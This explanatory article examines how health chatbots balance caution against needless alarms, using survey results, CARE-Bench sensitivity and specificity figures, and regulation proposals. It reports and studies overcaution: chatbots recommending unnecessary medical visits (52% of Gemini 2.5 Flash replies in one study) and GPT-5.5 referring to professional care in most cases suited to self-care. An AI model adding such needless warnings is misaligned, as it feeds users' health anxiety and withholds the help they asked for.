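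In August 2025, researchers asked three chatbots 21 questions about health worries. In one, a user asked about rabies because a dog had passed close by and might have touched them. The researchers judged that Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended an unnecessary medical visit in 52% of its replies, GPT-5 in 19% and the Chinese model Qwen in none.

These percentages are only illustrative. Two of the researchers, who have or have had OCD, supplied the questions, and one of them labelled the replies. A second person's labels for a sample of ten agreed only moderately with theirs. More direct reassurance may bring relief, but it can also keep the reassurance loop going. GPT-5 and Qwen directly reassured users in more than half of their replies, but only 24% of their replies offered help with anxiety.

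Too much caution also has drawbacks for people without an anxiety disorder. Unnecessary urgent visits can add to crowding in emergency departments. Hua and colleagues point to research on hospital alarms and prescribing software, where frequent low-value alerts lead staff to override or ignore them. Repeated advice to see a doctor already annoyed some users of the exercise coach Beebo.

Guo and colleagues object to the argument that missed emergencies are far worse than unnecessary visits. They say it treats the suffering of anxious people as acceptable for the sake of everyone else's safety. They cite research suggesting that 30–50% of people who look up health questions online have health anxiety. That figure is probably too high for chatbot users in general, many of whom are asking about protein or bedtimes.

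They argue more convincingly that a model with stronger reasoning could give fewer needless warnings without missing more emergencies. They accept erring on the side of caution as a compromise until models improve.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that a chatbot identifies as urgent. Specificity is the share of other cases that it correctly identifies as non-urgent. Making a chatbot warn more readily usually raises its sensitivity and lowers its specificity.

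CARE-Bench gives both rates for real models. Suppose that 1,000 people describe symptoms and 20 of them need urgent care. If the models performed as they did in the test with the short instruction, the results would be:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Emergencies caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90.2% | 83.5% | 18 | 162 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 91.7% | 17 | 81 |
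| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.5% | 91.7% | 15 | 81 |
| Gemini Pro | 62.7% | 94.0% | 13 | 59 |

Compared with Gemini Pro, GPT-5.5 would raise about 19 more false alarms for each extra emergency it caught. That seems worthwhile if the emergencies are heart attacks. But a setting that is right for a symptom checker can be too cautious for a fitness coach. If only two in 1,000 of the coach's users needed urgent care, as might be the case, GPT-5.5 would raise about 190 more false alarms for each extra emergency it caught.

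Harm also depends on whether users act on a chatbot's warnings. To use hypothetical response rates, if only half of GPT-5.5's users acted on its frequent warnings and 80% of Gemini Pro's users acted on theirs, about nine people with emergencies would get help through GPT-5.5 and ten through Gemini Pro. This would happen even though GPT-5.5 recognised more of the emergencies. A developer who measures only the chatbot's replies would miss this effect.

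The results for the two Claude models support Guo and colleagues' argument. Both models had the same rate of false alarms, but Opus caught more emergencies, so a developer can sometimes improve one rate without worsening the other. The test included only 51 urgent cases, though, and the models differed by five.

Some patients need more cautious advice. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* found that three chatbots identified every urgent case among patients having cancer treatment, but recommended immediate or same-day assessment for some problems that could have waited 24 hours. Sending patients for assessment too early is better than sending them too late when their treatment may leave them open to severe infection.

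### Proposals for regulation and what developers have changed

In a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, Liu and Liu propose regulating health chatbots according to what they can do, whereas US law relies mostly on what the maker intends them to do. If a product sold as a wellness coach could triage symptoms or recommend medicines, it would need certification for those functions. The requirements would be stricter the more severe, urgent, and hard to reverse the possible harm is, the more easily users can act on the advice, and the more people use the product.

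One example is a hypothetical coach that gives mood, sleep and activity advice to more than a million people aged 13 to 25. It would fall into the highest risk category. Before release, its developer would have to test how it handles crises and check whether it treats different groups fairly. After a critical incident, the company would switch off the feature involved within 24 hours where possible and notify the regulator within 72 hours where required. Major updates might need a new independent assessment.

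This would stop companies from avoiding scrutiny by calling a product a coach, and would help produce the injury reports that are missing now. But Liu and Liu designed the framework for dedicated health products, and many people ask general-purpose chatbots about their health instead. A rule based on capability would probably put every general-purpose chatbot in the highest category, since all of them can discuss medicines. Regulators would then need to decide whether to certify the whole chatbot or only its responses about health. Liu and Liu acknowledge that certification and several of their other proposals are still conceptual.

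Lin, a clinician, argues that chatbots must get much better at asking for information that patients don't know is relevant. His post, *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, appeared on a blog of the American Academy of Family Physicians' journal and represents his own opinion, not the academy's policy. Guo and colleagues cite the American Psychological Association's warning that general chatbots aren't designed for mental health support, though the association acknowledges that it can't stop people from using them for that.

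OpenAI says it has already improved in the area that concerns Lin, with newer models that are better at recognising when they need more context and at catching red flags. CARE-Bench partly supports the claim about red flags for GPT-5.5. With the short instruction, the model missed 9.8% of urgent cases, the lowest rate of the 11 models. Without it, as most people would use the model, it missed 15.7%. Even with the instruction, it recommended professional care in 56.9% of the cases where it should have asked for more information or suggested self-care.
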